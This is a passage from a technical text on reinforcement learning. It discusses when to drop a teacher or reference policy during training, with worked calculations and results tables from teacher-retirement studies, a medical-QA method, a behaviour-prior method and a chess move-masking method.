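Jump-Start RL gives the learner more steps to control each time its performance passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues drop the teacher permanently once the student has stopped getting closer to it and the student's recent success rate is at least 90% of the teacher's. They check both conditions every five training steps. After the teacher is dropped, the student trains on reward alone.

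A short calculation explains why the distance between student and teacher is informative. Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the reward fastest, and h the direction that increases the distance from the teacher fastest. With a weight of λ on imitation, training moves the parameters along g − λh, so the distance changes at the rate

g · h − λ|h|²

If the distance has stopped falling, g · h must be at least λ|h|². Unless h is zero, g · h is positive, so moving towards the teacher now reduces the reward. The calculation ignores noise and applies only to small updates.

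These are the results of different retirement times for a model with 3 billion parameters on the household tasks. The teacher succeeded on 79.7% of tasks, and training lasted 150 steps:

| Teacher dropped at step | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (no teacher) | 75.0% |
| 50 | 89.0% |
| 60 (both conditions) | 93.8% |
| 75 | 91.4% |
| 100 | 89.0% |
| Never | 82.8% |

The test set had only 128 tasks, so the difference between 93.8% and 89.0% is six tasks and could easily be luck. Results at other threshold settings were also irregular, with 90.6% at step 55 and 89.1% at step 65. The stronger finding is that every retirement time from step 50 to step 100 did better than keeping the teacher or never having one. The exact step may matter much less than having a teacher and then retiring it.

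### Dropping the teacher's answers one at a time

A learner may overtake its teacher on some problems long before others. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore decide separately for each problem whether to use the teacher's answer. They trained language models on medical questions with GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question. The learner writes eight answers to each question, and a teacher supplies one more. The teacher's answer replaces one of the eight only if its reward is higher than the best of them. For example, the program uses a teacher's answer that scores 0.7 when the learner's best scores 0.6, but not when the learner's best also scores 0.7.

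These are the scores on HealthBench, a test in which a grader checks medical answers against criteria written by physicians:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Teacher alone (GPT-5 Chat) | 51.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 59.8 |
| Teacher's answers always included | 52.7 |
| Teacher's answers dropped once the learner matches them | 65.4 |

Always including the teacher's answers was worse than having no teacher and left the learner close to the teacher's own score, much as learners fall towards the level of a weaker teacher in on-policy distillation. The researchers also tested two looser rules, which dropped a teacher answer only if it failed to beat the learner's average answer or its worst answer. Both rules did better than keeping every teacher answer but worse than requiring each one to beat the learner's best answer. Progress stalled earlier under rules that kept more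 teacher answers.

The method also strengthens updates for words in the teacher's answers that the learner considers unlikely. The version that always included the teacher's answers kept this feature, which may have increased the harm. But in a separate test without the feature, dropping the teacher's answers still gave substantially better results than keeping them.

The rule quickly drops the teacher's answers when answers are graded only as right or wrong. If the learner is right 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of its eight answers is right is 94%. The program would then use the teacher's answer at most 6% of the time, even though the learner still usually fails. This does little harm because the program repeats the comparison each time, and it uses the teacher's answer again whenever that answer is right and all eight of the learner's are wrong.

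The teacher's quality had surprisingly little effect on the final score, which was 67.2 with a strong teacher and 66.0 with a much weaker one. The program used the strong teacher for longer, but by the end of training it was rejecting nearly all of either teacher's answers.

### Updating the reference

Replacing the reference policy in a KL penalty with the learner's current policy loosens the penalty much as lowering β does. The risk is that if the learner has almost stopped taking an action, the updated penalty will discourage it from taking that action again.

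Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation*, reduce this risk by training a separate network to propose actions. It learns to reproduce actions from the replay buffer, but the training also pushes it towards actions that the critic values highly, so it can propose actions that the learner has never tried. In each state, the program takes the proposal with the highest estimated value, ã, and pulls the learner towards it with a weight proportional to

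max[Q(s, ã) − Q(s, learner's action), 0]

divided by the average of this quantity over the batch. Suppose the proposals in four states look better than the learner's actions by 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2. The average of the positive parts is 0.1, so the relative weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The pull disappears wherever the learner's own action looks at least as good, without a schedule.

Gao and colleagues report faster and more stable learning on simulated control tasks. They also claim to prove that the proposals always include an action better than the learner's, but this can't be true once the learner is optimal. In practice, the critic's extrapolation errors can lead the learner towards bad actions, because the critic both shapes and evaluates the proposals.

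### Masks that push the learner off its habits

The masks so far have kept the learner close to what a designer considers sensible. In the chess method *VAM*, a mask instead temporarily forbids the moves the learner already tends to choose. The learner, a language model, receives a position and a list of allowed moves, which can initially include every legal move. It answers eight times. If none of its answers is the move a chess engine rates highest, the program removes those moves from the list and asks again, up to four rounds in total. The learner trains on the answers from every round.

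Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. The model chooses one move 95% of the time, and the other 29, including the best one, share the remaining 5% equally. In 32 ordinary attempts, the chance of seeing the best move is about 5%. If the program removes the most likely move after the first eight attempts, each remaining move has a chance of about 3.5% per attempt, which rises as more moves are removed. Over four rounds of eight attempts, the chance of finding the best move is about 70%, if the model keeps choosing equally among the remaining moves.

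At both 3 and 7 billion parameters, models trained this way were more accurate on 10,000 chess puzzles than models trained with GRPO without the changing mask. The smaller model trained with the mask also did better than the larger one trained without it. In full games against a chess engine, the models trained with the mask made better moves on average.

The method needs a rule for when to stop removing moves. In chess, an engine can provide the target in advance by rating every legal move. Many tasks have no such evaluator and too many actions to list. A designer could still run a fixed number of rounds and keep whatever earns the most reward, but this would require extra attempts in states where the learner's first choice was already the best.

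### Signs of releasing too early or too late

The training curves usually give some indication of whether the timing was wrong:

| What to watch | Released too early | Released too late |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Falls at release and doesn't recover | Levels off near the controller's or teacher's level, then rises after release |
| Learner acting alone | Much worse than with help | As good as or better than with help |
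| Distance from the reference | Grows while the return falls | Stops shrinking, or grows despite the penalty |
| Corrections | Become large and erratic | Stay at the cap |
| Groups of attempts | Often contain no success | Regularly beat the teacher's answer |

A brief fall in the return is normal at handover. A flat curve may mean that the restriction is hiding better policies, or that the learner has already reached the best possible one. To distinguish these cases, the designer can save the learner's current state and continue training from it with and without the restriction, using several runs of each. If the unrestricted runs do better, the restriction should already have been lifted. If they fall behind and stay there, the designer can return to the saved state and keep the restriction for longer.

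Yu and colleagues made the reverse comparison by dropping the teacher at step 60, then restoring it at step 90 in one version of the run. Restoring the teacher brought no improvement, while the version without it kept improving and finished with a higher success rate. Step 60 doesn't seem to have been too early to drop the teacher, at least in this task.
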